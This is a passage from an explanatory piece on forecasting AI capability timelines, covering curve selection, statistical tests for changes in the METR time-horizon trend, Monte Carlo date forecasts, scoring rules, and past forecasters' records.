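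At least one of the curves a forecaster tries should never reach the milestone. *AI 2027* shows why in its forecast of when AI would reach a score of 1.5 on the RE-Bench research problems. It assumed a ceiling of 2 and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 hardly changed the result. But titotal noted that all of these ceilings are above the target, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 no model would ever reach it. A logistic fit with a free ceiling put the benchmark close to its maximum already, so the data gave no reason to choose 2.

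Forecasters have to base the weights on mechanisms, because the curves' fit to the data can't determine them. Steady growth is reasonable if developers keep finding new methods as old ones stop yielding gains. Growth could accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* added this effect to all its curves, so even the one it called exponential bends upward over time. A forecaster who makes the same adjustment would count the effect twice by also using it to justify more weight on acceleration.

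*METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a reason to expect slower growth. Developers have rapidly increased the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and they can't do this indefinitely. If the share were 5% and doubled every six months, it would reach 80% in two years. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow little faster than the total. For the time horizon to reach a ceiling, rather than just grow more slowly, there would need to be a different cause, such as a lack of month-long training tasks.

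The following example starts from a 10-hour horizon that currently doubles every four months. The S-curves are logistic in hours.

| Curve | Months until one month (167 hours) | Months until one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% faster | 14 | 22 |
| Steady four-month doubling | 16 | 31 |
| Seven-month doubling after the first eight months | 22 | 48 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 17 | Never |
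| S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours | 25 | Never |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | Never | Never |

A ceiling of 1,000 hours delays the one-month (167-hour) milestone by only about a month, while a ceiling of 100 hours rules it out. The forecaster therefore needs a probability that the ceiling is below or close to 167 hours, but doesn't need to estimate it exactly.

Suppose the forecaster gives 45% to steady growth, 20% to acceleration, 25% to the slower pace and 10% to a ceiling of 100 hours, and that each of the three dates has a standard error of six months. The chance of reaching one month within 18 months is then about 63% with steady growth, 75% with acceleration, 25% with the slower pace and zero with the ceiling, which gives a weighted total of 50%. Moving 20 percentage points from steady growth to the ceiling lowers the total to 37%. These weights are judgments, so a forecaster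 should publish the separate figures along with the total so that a reader who thinks a ceiling is more likely can recalculate it.

New results should change the weights on the three curves slowly. After a year, the horizon would be 64 hours if growth slows toward a ceiling of 200 hours, 80 hours if growth is steady and 104 hours if growth accelerates. A single measurement with METR's usual error could fit all three. The accelerating curve takes about 17 months to get one doubling ahead of the steady one, and by then both horizons have passed one month of work.

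## Telling a change of pace from noise

The answer to the one-month question depends heavily on whether the doubling time really fell from seven months to about four after 2024. A *change of pace* is a lasting change in a trend's slope, unlike a one-time jump, which raises only the level.

### One line or two

The usual test compares a straight line with a line that can bend once:

y = a + b × t + c × max(t − T, 0)

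Here y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, t is time in years and T is the date of the bend. The slope is b before T and b + c afterward, so c is the change of pace in doublings per year.

Suppose the doubling time shortens from seven months to four, which makes c about 1.3 doublings per year. The forecaster has six results on each side of the bend, one every 2.4 months, and they scatter by half a doubling. Even if the forecaster knows the date of the bend, T, the 95% margin of error on c is 1.9, so more than two years of results can't rule out a straight line. With eight results on each side, the margin falls to 1.2, which is just small enough to rule out a straight line if the estimate of c matches the true value.

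A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more values to adjust. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) penalizes them:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the sum of squared distances from the line, n is the number of results, and k is the number of fitted values. A lower score is better. A straight line has two fitted values, and a bent line has four if the fit also chooses T. For the bent line to score better, it has to reduce RSS by about a third with 12 results, or about a sixth with 40.

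Searching for T also produces false alarms. Someone who tries every possible date and reports the best one has run many tests, although tests at neighboring dates largely repeat one another. If the search amounts to four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of finding a significant bend in a steady trend is 19%. A good way to correct for this is to simulate a thousand straight trends with the real release dates and scatter, search each for its best bend, and count how many look as convincing as the bend in the data. Forecasters can avoid the search by taking the date from an outside event, such as the first release of a new kind of model, but only if they choose the event before seeing the trend.

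A one-time jump can easily look like a change of pace. A sudden gain of one doubling, followed by a return to the old seven-month doubling time, gives the same horizon after nine months as a lasting switch to a four-month doubling time. After two years the two differ by 1.6 doublings, which is finally large compared with the usual error.

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four indicators and compared how well they predicted later results. On three of the four, two lines predicted best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the data suggest both a jump and a change of pace. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch does not give a precise new rate.

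### A running sum of forecast errors

The tests above look back over a finished series. A forecaster who wants to notice a change as it happens can fix the old trend line, forecast each new result from it, and keep a running sum of the errors:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + eₙ − 0.5)

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, tracks whether results keep beating the forecast. Each new result adds its error eₙ, minus 0.5, to the sum. The error is the result minus the forecast, divided by the usual size of an error. While the old trend holds, subtracting 0.5 each time pulls the sum back toward zero. If the errors average more than 0.5, the sum grows, and the forecaster flags a possible change of pace when it passes a threshold.

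The table assumes one record-setting model every two months, a usual error of half a doubling, and a doubling time that falls from seven months to four. The delays shown are for results that lie exactly on the new trend.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 6.5 years | 8 months |
| 3 | 20 years | 10 months |
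| 5 | More than 150 years | 12 months |

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but later detection. The tradeoff looks favorable here, with two extra months of delay cutting false alarms to a third, because the calculation assumes that the old trend is known perfectly and that errors are independent. If the estimated slope of the old trend is slightly too low, the errors grow steadily even when the pace hasn't changed. Errors for related models also tend to be in the same direction, which causes more false alarms. A forecaster who refits the line after every release will detect changes late or never, because the line bends toward the new results and the errors shrink.

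### The time-horizon acceleration, date by date

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon of AI models was doubling every 212 days, or about seven months (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). The suspicion that the pace had increased was based on about six models. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, their horizons were roughly 6, 9, 18, 29, 39 and 56 minutes. An exponential trend fitted to these six points has a doubling time of 3.8 months, with a 95% interval of about 3.0 to 5.2 months.

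Taken alone, that excludes a doubling time of seven months. If the pace hadn't changed, a deviation this large would occur about 1% of the time, or 4% if choosing 2024 as the start counts as four tests. But the calculation treats the six models as independent, although several came from the same developer and all attempted the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues also got a doubling time of about three months from 2024 models alone and thought it too fragile to extrapolate. They added very short tasks so they could include GPT-2 and GPT-3. This gave a much better estimate of the long-run slope, though results from 2019 can't show whether the pace changed in 2024.

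A careful forecaster could have taken the faster pace as the better guess for the near future while still giving considerable weight to the long-run doubling time of seven months. In a later revision of their paper, Kwa and colleagues put the central date for a one-month horizon at mid-2029 if the long-run trend holds, but most likely at 2027, or even late 2026, if the recent one does. They said it was unclear whether the difference between the trends was noise and called for a formal test.

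GPT-5 was released in August 2025 with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) described a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. Measured from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5's horizon implies a doubling about every four months, but this is a comparison of two models, not a fitted trend.

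GPT-5 did provide a fair test, because both rates were on record before its release. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the seven-month pace predicted about 95 minutes for August, and a four-month pace predicted about 142. The result was very close to the faster prediction, but with an error of half a doubling, that result was only about 1.75 times as likely under the faster pace. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should have raised their probability for the faster one to about 64%.

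In November 2025, two models released less than a week apart gave opposite impressions of the pace of progress. The horizon had grown from 94 minutes with o3 in April to 173 minutes with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a doubling every eight months, which suggested that the old pace had returned. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 289 minutes, which shortened the doubling time since o3 to four and a half months.

The running sum is steadier, but it depends so much on where the trend line starts that an alarm justifies little more than a closer look. If the line starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes and doubles every 212 days, the sum over the later record-setting models on the same suite, from o3 to Opus 4.5, passes 1 with GPT-5 in August and 3 with Opus 4.5 in November. If the line starts at 67 minutes, which is well within the error for a single model, the sum stays near zero until Opus 4.5 and ends at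 only 1.1.

**January 2026.** METR's revised suite changed the estimates again. These are METR's doubling times in days:

| Models in the fit | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (old scores for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 (interval 129 to 211) | 131 (interval 107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The estimated doubling time fell from 212 days in March 2025 to 131 days in January 2026, but almost none of this apparent 60% speedup happened during those ten months. In doublings a year, the rise is from 1.72 to 2.79. About 0.14 of that comes from updating the long-run fit, 0.34 from leaving out models released before 2023, and the remaining 0.58, a little more than half, from the new version of the test.

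The fits also overlap, since every model in the bottom row is in the rows above it. Much of the difference between the 2023 and 2024 rows comes from a flat stretch in which the GPT-4 models of March and November 2023 had almost the same horizon on version 1.1. A fit that begins in 2024 leaves out most of that stretch and keeps the steep climb that followed.

By then a careful forecaster could conclude that the frontier's doubling time since 2023 had been shorter than seven months, because both intervals in the middle row exclude a seven-month doubling time. It was still uncertain when the change had happened and whether the current doubling time was three months or four and a half.

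**February to April 2026.** Opus 4.6 seemed to show a further burst. Before METR's correction, GPT-5.2 had scored 394 minutes and Opus 4.6 scored 870 just 56 days later. From this pair, akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated a doubling time of 49 days and inferred a specific breakthrough at Anthropic. But if each score has METR's usual error, the gain was 1.1 doublings with a margin of about 1.4, so the true gain could have been zero. Lee wrote in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artifact. That was the right conclusion for those months, and it didn't weaken the evidence for a faster pace since 2023. akimakimov reports that with Opus 4.6 included, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 123 days, hardly different from January's.

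In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues' update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. METR had changed the suite again, so it isn't safe to read this as another speedup from January's 131 days or as a slowdown from the 89 days. To find out whether the pace changed during 2026, a forecaster needs two fits on the same suite, one ending in late 2025 and one continuing through 2026.

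The old seven-month doubling time is nonetheless hard to defend for checkable software tasks, because estimates from different task suites and starting dates now all fall between about 3 and 4.5 months. For the one-month question, four doublings would take 16 months at a four-month doubling time and a little over 14 at 3.6 months. That difference is much smaller than the one between four months and seven, since four doublings at the old rate would take 28 months.

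### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

A second indicator, Epoch AI's capabilities index, shows a similar change. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before and 15 after. Epoch also finds a 40% speedup in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

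The size of the break depends on where the earlier period begins. The index rose by about 8 points a year between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, which Epoch's table puts at 127.3 points. It rose by 4 points a year if the period starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and by little more than 1 if it starts with the first GPT-4 in March 2023. The later rate is about 15 points a year in each case, so the speedup could be twofold or more than tenfold. The twofold figure depends on the oldest scores, which are very uncertain. GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116, and Epoch advises caution about estimates from before 2023.

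Epoch AI also split the models by type instead of date, and found that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Reasoning models can't fully explain a break in April 2024, five months before their first release. Either the estimated date is off by some months, which is quite possible with so few record-setting models, or something else had already begun to change.

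The agreement between the two indicators is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because both measure largely the same models and an unusually good release raises both. If the errors of two equally precise indicators have a correlation of ρ, the pair is worth 2/(1 + ρ) independent indicators, or about 1.2 when ρ is 0.7. The two do use different tests, so a mislabeled task in METR's suite cannot distort the index. This makes it less likely that errors in METR's task lengths explain the whole acceleration.

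Ho and colleagues found a close relation between the index and time horizons, but we can't infer the size of ρ from it. Any two quantities that rise for years will be strongly correlated, even if their short-term ups and downs are unrelated. A better check is to subtract each indicator's trend and see whether the same models stand out in both.

The index and the time horizon also share a bias toward the skills developers have been training for. The three indicators that sped up in Epoch's April study all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily have gone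 undetected. The index and the time horizon are therefore fairly good evidence that progress sped up on checkable tasks, but weak evidence about other work.

Since then, a possible second speedup has again raised the question of whether capabilities jumped once or began improving at a faster rate. thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that Anthropic's internal models point to a steeper slope. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one. Epoch estimated the 2024 break before it moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*), so the date and size of that break could change with the new scores.

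### Where the confirmation lag comes from

If the METR trend changed in October 2024, about 15 months passed before the January 2026 revision gave an interval that clearly excluded the old rate. For the index, the analysis that reported the break came about 20 months after April 2024. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows nearly fourteenfold in 15 months, almost enough to go from 10 hours to one month.

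Part of the lag comes from waiting for new models. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with leaders staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. Records have come more slowly in METR's January series, which has 11 record-setting models from March 2023 to November 2025, or about one every three months.

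Testing then adds at least a week or two, and METR warns that its limited capacity can make the delay longer. A single score can be published almost immediately, but a new suite or a reanalysis takes longer. The January revision came out two months after the newest model it included.

Most of the lag comes from waiting for enough results. In the earlier example with a result every 2.4 months, nine results gave a 92% chance of excluding the seven-month pace, and the ninth arrives almost 22 months after the change. Testing and publication might add another month, but only for the last model, because evaluators finish the others during the wait. A running sum can signal a change in less than half the time because it also uses the level of the old trend, but it leaves the new rate uncertain.

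Adding results helps less than one might hope. At a steady rate of r results a year over D years, the slope's standard error is roughly

s × √(12/(r × D³))

where s is the scatter. To reach a given precision, D has to grow or shrink with the cube root of s²/r. Doubling the number of comparable models therefore shortens the wait by only 21%, while halving the scatter shortens it by 37%. For an evaluator with a limited budget, more long tasks with measured human times may be worth more than tests of additional models, provided that measurement error causes most of the scatter. If the scatter comes from real differences between releases, better tests will not reduce it.

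### Recessions and output gaps

Economists face the same delay, even with far more data. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when US recessions begin and end, and it waits until later data revisions are unlikely to change its decision. In December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. The recession was already two-thirds over. It ended in June 2009, and the committee announced the end 15 months later. In 2020, the committee took only four months to recognize the start of the pandemic recession, because output and employment fell so much. By the same logic, a change from seven months to four should take much longer to confirm than a change from seven months to one.

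The *output gap*, the difference between what an economy produces and its estimated potential, is a closer parallel to a new AI trend. Central banks use it to judge whether the economy is overheating. *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2002) compared the estimates that several standard methods would have given at the time with those the same methods gave years later, and found that the revisions were about as large as the gap itself.

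This happened mainly because the trend at the end of a series depends heavily on data that don't exist yet, and less because of corrections to the published statistics. A strong final year might be a boom above an unchanged trend or the start of faster growth, and only the following years can show which. METR's January revision was mostly a correction to past scores. Even with perfect scores, a forecaster looking at Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would have had to wait for later models to learn whether it was ahead of the trend or part of a faster one.

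## Giving a dated forecast and scoring it

Forecasters can give a date before the data settle the pace of progress and the shape of its curve by quantifying each uncertainty and combining them in a simulation. If they wait for the data, the date will come too late for anyone to use. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does this in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) with Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the date many times with inputs drawn at random.

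### Simulating the crossing date

Each run draws a current level, a growth rate, a curve and a threshold. It then records the date on which the horizon first reaches the threshold, or "never". The share of runs that cross by a given date is the probability for that date. With 10,000 runs, the standard error from random sampling is at most half a percentage point, far smaller than the errors in the inputs. If growth is steady, the calculation in each run is

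months until crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

The one-month example uses only what a forecaster could have known in March 2026. It starts from the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February. METR's interval for that model reaches 66 hours, but earlier models' scores make values near the top unlikely, so the example uses 5 to 29 hours as its 95% range. The curves have the same weights as before: 45% for steady growth, 20% for doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, 25% for a slowdown to a seven-month doubling time after eight months, and 10% for a ceiling of 100 hours. Record-setting models have come out about every three months, so each run adds a random wait of up to three months for the next release.

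With every input at its central value and no wait, the horizon reaches 167 hours after 15 months, in May 2027. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay put:

| Input | Central value | Alternatives | Months until crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 12 hours | 5 to 29 hours | 20 to 10 |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 3 to 5.3 months | 11 to 20 |
| Curve | Steady | Accelerating, slowing, ceiling | 13, 21, never |
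| Wait for a release | None | Up to 3 months | 15 to 18 |
| Threshold | 167 hours | 205 to 640 hours | 16 to 23 |

The simulation keeps the threshold at 167 hours on the scale of METR's version 1.1. The alternatives of 205 and 640 hours are the two conversions of a one-month horizon from version 1.0, so they matter only if the question doesn't say which version it means. Drawing the other inputs together gives these probabilities:

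| By the end of | Chance that a model has reached one month |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% |
| June 2027 | 43% |
| 2027 | 76% |
| 2028 | 90% |

The median date is late July 2027, and the 20th and 80th percentiles are April 2027 and February 2028. The forecast has no average date because some runs never cross the threshold. Of the 24% chance that no model crosses it by the end of 2027, the ceiling accounts for 10 percentage points, the slowdown for 11 and steady growth for only 3. Better measurements of today's models would therefore do little to reduce that 24%.

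Among the runs with steady growth, uncertainty about the current level causes 58% of the variance (measured on a log scale) and uncertainty about the rate causes 42%. For a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the shares would be 27% and 73%, because an error in the rate grows with every doubling and an error in the level doesn't. The calculation treats the two errors as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty. If the newest model's score is too high, the estimated level and the fitted slope will both be too high, and each makes the forecast date earlier.

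The same arithmetic works for other indicators. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than its human software engineers. They prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that the threshold is 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

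This makes the threshold clearer but the starting level much vaguer. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought that was too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs, the forecast date for the Automated Coder is May 2029 if the current uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

### Naming the test, and its replacement

In mid-January, Cotra made her forecast for the end of 2026. METR replaced its suite that month and again in November, so "the longest time horizon on METR's tasks" could refer to three different tests. In the one-month example, confusing versions 1.0 and 1.1 could move the date by up to eight months, about as much as the whole uncertainty in the doubling time.

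A question should therefore name the version and date of the scoring method. Version 1.1 could not measure horizons anywhere near 167 hours, so anyone who named it in March 2026 also needed a rule for handling its successor.

A forecast about a test score needs a rule for what happens if the evaluator retires the test. Under one workable rule, a qualifying result published before the retirement still counts. If there is none, the question moves to the successor test, and scores are converted using models that took both tests. The question then resolves only if every plausible conversion gives the same answer. If the conversions disagree, named judges decide by a fixed date, and the question is void if they can't. The forecaster should also state the chance that the question ends up void.

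Using judges to score forecasts can also cause problems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting surveys, revised an early report after titotal and others pointed out an error in how it had framed a question that depended on panelists' later opinions, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Voiding questions when their tests are retired can also bias a forecasting record. Evaluators often retire a test because models have nearly solved it, so the voided questions tend to be those on which progress was fastest. Scores on the remaining questions then make forecasters look better at anticipating fast progress than they were.

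Forecasts can also be hard to score even when no test has been retired. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey by the publication AI Digest. One survey question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the recorded outcome changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after the review came out, which doubled the error of the median forecast of 60%. The final score on RE-Bench covered only five of its seven tasks.

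### Scoring a probability and an interval

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 76% forecast of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 would score 0.06 if a model reaches it by then and 0.58 if none does.

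The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster really believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the same whatever the forecaster says, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 76% but says 95% to sound confident adds 0.036 to the expected score.

A date forecast can give a probability for each of several cutoff dates. If a model first reaches one month in September 2027, the four probabilities in the table have an average score of 0.06. If no model has reached it by the end of 2028, their average score is 0.39. This method works even if the event never happens, but all four scores depend on the same event, so together they test the forecaster only once.

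For a quantity such as the horizon at year's end, people often check how many outcomes fall inside the stated intervals. An 80% interval should contain the truth about 80% of the time. A forecaster can achieve that with uselessly wide intervals, so the *interval score* penalizes width as well:

width + (2/α) × distance outside the interval

Here α is the probability that the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the interval, and the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside it. For time horizons, it makes sense to measure both the interval's width and the distance in doublings.

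Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, so α is 0.4 and the score rises by 5 for each doubling by which the outcome falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. Her interval is 1.4 doublings wide, so it would score 1.4 if the year ended at 30 hours and 8.0 if it ended at 100. An interval from 10 to 100 hours would score 3.3 in both cases, so her narrower interval does better only if the outcome is inside or close to it.

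### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

By March, Cotra expected the outcome to be well outside her January 20th-to-80th percentile range. She guessed that the 50% horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it, compared with her January median of 24. In January she had given a horizon that long about a 1% chance, assuming the upper part of her distribution was normal in doublings. Just missing the range would have meant little, because results should fall outside a 20th-to-80th percentile range 40% of the time.

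She didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because METR's test was close to saturation, and relied more on the individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Agents had also done some very precisely specified work that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress at the recent pace, agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks.

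The January forecast's main error was its growth rate. Going from 5 hours in late November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of just under six months. A four-month doubling time would have given about 49 hours, already above her 80th percentile.

Cotra also wonders whether the measure will still be meaningful for tasks this long. People can rarely split a one-hour task, but they can usually divide a month-long project among themselves. If AI agents could do the same, a model that consistently completes 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. Still, the possibility is a reason to give some weight to acceleration just below the one-month threshold.

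### Tournaments and surveys

Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The largest early record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 domain experts and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions resolved so far.

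Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

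The 2.3% forecast for the olympiad, scored as a yes-or-no forecast, gets a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible. But the four outcomes aren't independent, because largely the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

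Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's members typically beat a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slowly changing quantities, which simple rules tend to handle well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule either.

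AI Digest's survey for 2025 had a better record on benchmarks. Its 421 participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of the year:

| Question | Known at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the human expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
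| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were too high for software repair and public concern and too low for cybersecurity and revenue. Epoch AI found that many participants had expected developers to avoid publishing Cybench scores that made their models look dangerous. Their forecasts therefore reflected what they thought companies would report as well as what they thought models could do.

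The $4.7 billion revenue figure was already out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If participants multiplied the old figure by their expected growth, the outdated starting point explains about half of the forecast error (on a log scale), and faster-than-expected growth explains the rest. A forecaster who treats an old time horizon as the current one makes the same mistake.

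The median participant also gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases in OpenAI's risk ratings, and all three happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. Across the whole survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

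The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that its second round in 2025 had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. LEAP told participants in that round that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours and asked them to forecast the longest at the end of the year.

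The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months from the start of the survey, so they in effect forecast that the old pace would continue. Yet the median expert gave an 80% horizon of eight hours an even chance of arriving by 2030, although at the seven-month pace it would arrive in about 17 months.

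LEAP also shows how a headline date can leave out the chance that the event never happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. If we interpolate between those years and include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the overall probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

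### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

Few forecasters have published as many dated revisions as Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. These are their medians, from Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026), AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August update. AGI here means AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

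| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

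Several newspapers overstated the forecast's shift to later dates. They compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the median of the new one. In a distribution with a long late tail, the most likely year comes before the median, so this comparison would show a delay even if the forecast had not changed.

Much of the shift in forecast dates in 2025 came from changes to the model rather than new data about AI. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) notes a correction in May that made Lifland's dates somewhat later. The December model then put full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The AI Futures Project says these modeling changes shifted its views more than the new evidence did.

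The original scenario was also too fast in places. In spring 2026, the group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-center construction, and that the speedup of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project accepted that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. By August, Lifland and colleagues had put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

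In April 2026, the forecast dates moved earlier for reasons that can be checked separately. After METR reported results from a new task suite and new models, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential starting at 1.5 hours, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months and the lower threshold by another six. His median moved by only about 18 months because his model has more parts than an exponential.

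The new doubling time was based on a series of models, but the lower threshold was based largely on one. Opus 4.6 influenced both inputs, so a single release counted twice. That can be legitimate, because a model may be both ahead of the trend and more useful than its score suggests.

### Learning or overreacting

One new model should move a forecast less when more models came before it. In the invented series used earlier, a last point half a doubling above the line shortened the wait for four doublings by about five months when the series had six points, and by less than one month when it had twelve. A forecaster who makes a larger revision needs some reason besides the new point.

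Probabilities allow a more general check for overreaction. If a forecaster revises correctly, today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. The squared revisions to a question, summed until it resolves, should therefore average p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. For a forecast that starts at 43%, that is 0.245. A forecaster who swings between 30% and 60% with every release adds 0.09 each time and exceeds that average after three swings. The sum for one question can exceed the average by chance, but a forecaster who exceeds it on most questions is reacting to noise.

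Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to evidence, because someone could have predicted the next revision. Kokotajlo's dates moved later throughout 2025 and then earlier throughout 2026, which looks a little like this fault in both years. But dates are a poor guide to this, since a median date naturally moves later while nothing happens. The project also clarified in August that its forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the earlier dates may not be forecasts of quite the same thing.

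Ryan Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5 was modest by this measure. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, which adds 0.01. He based the revision on the whole year's progress, though a reader asked whether he was reading too much into one release that OpenAI might have designed to be cheap. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by August was quite possible, and the best model reached little more than two hours.

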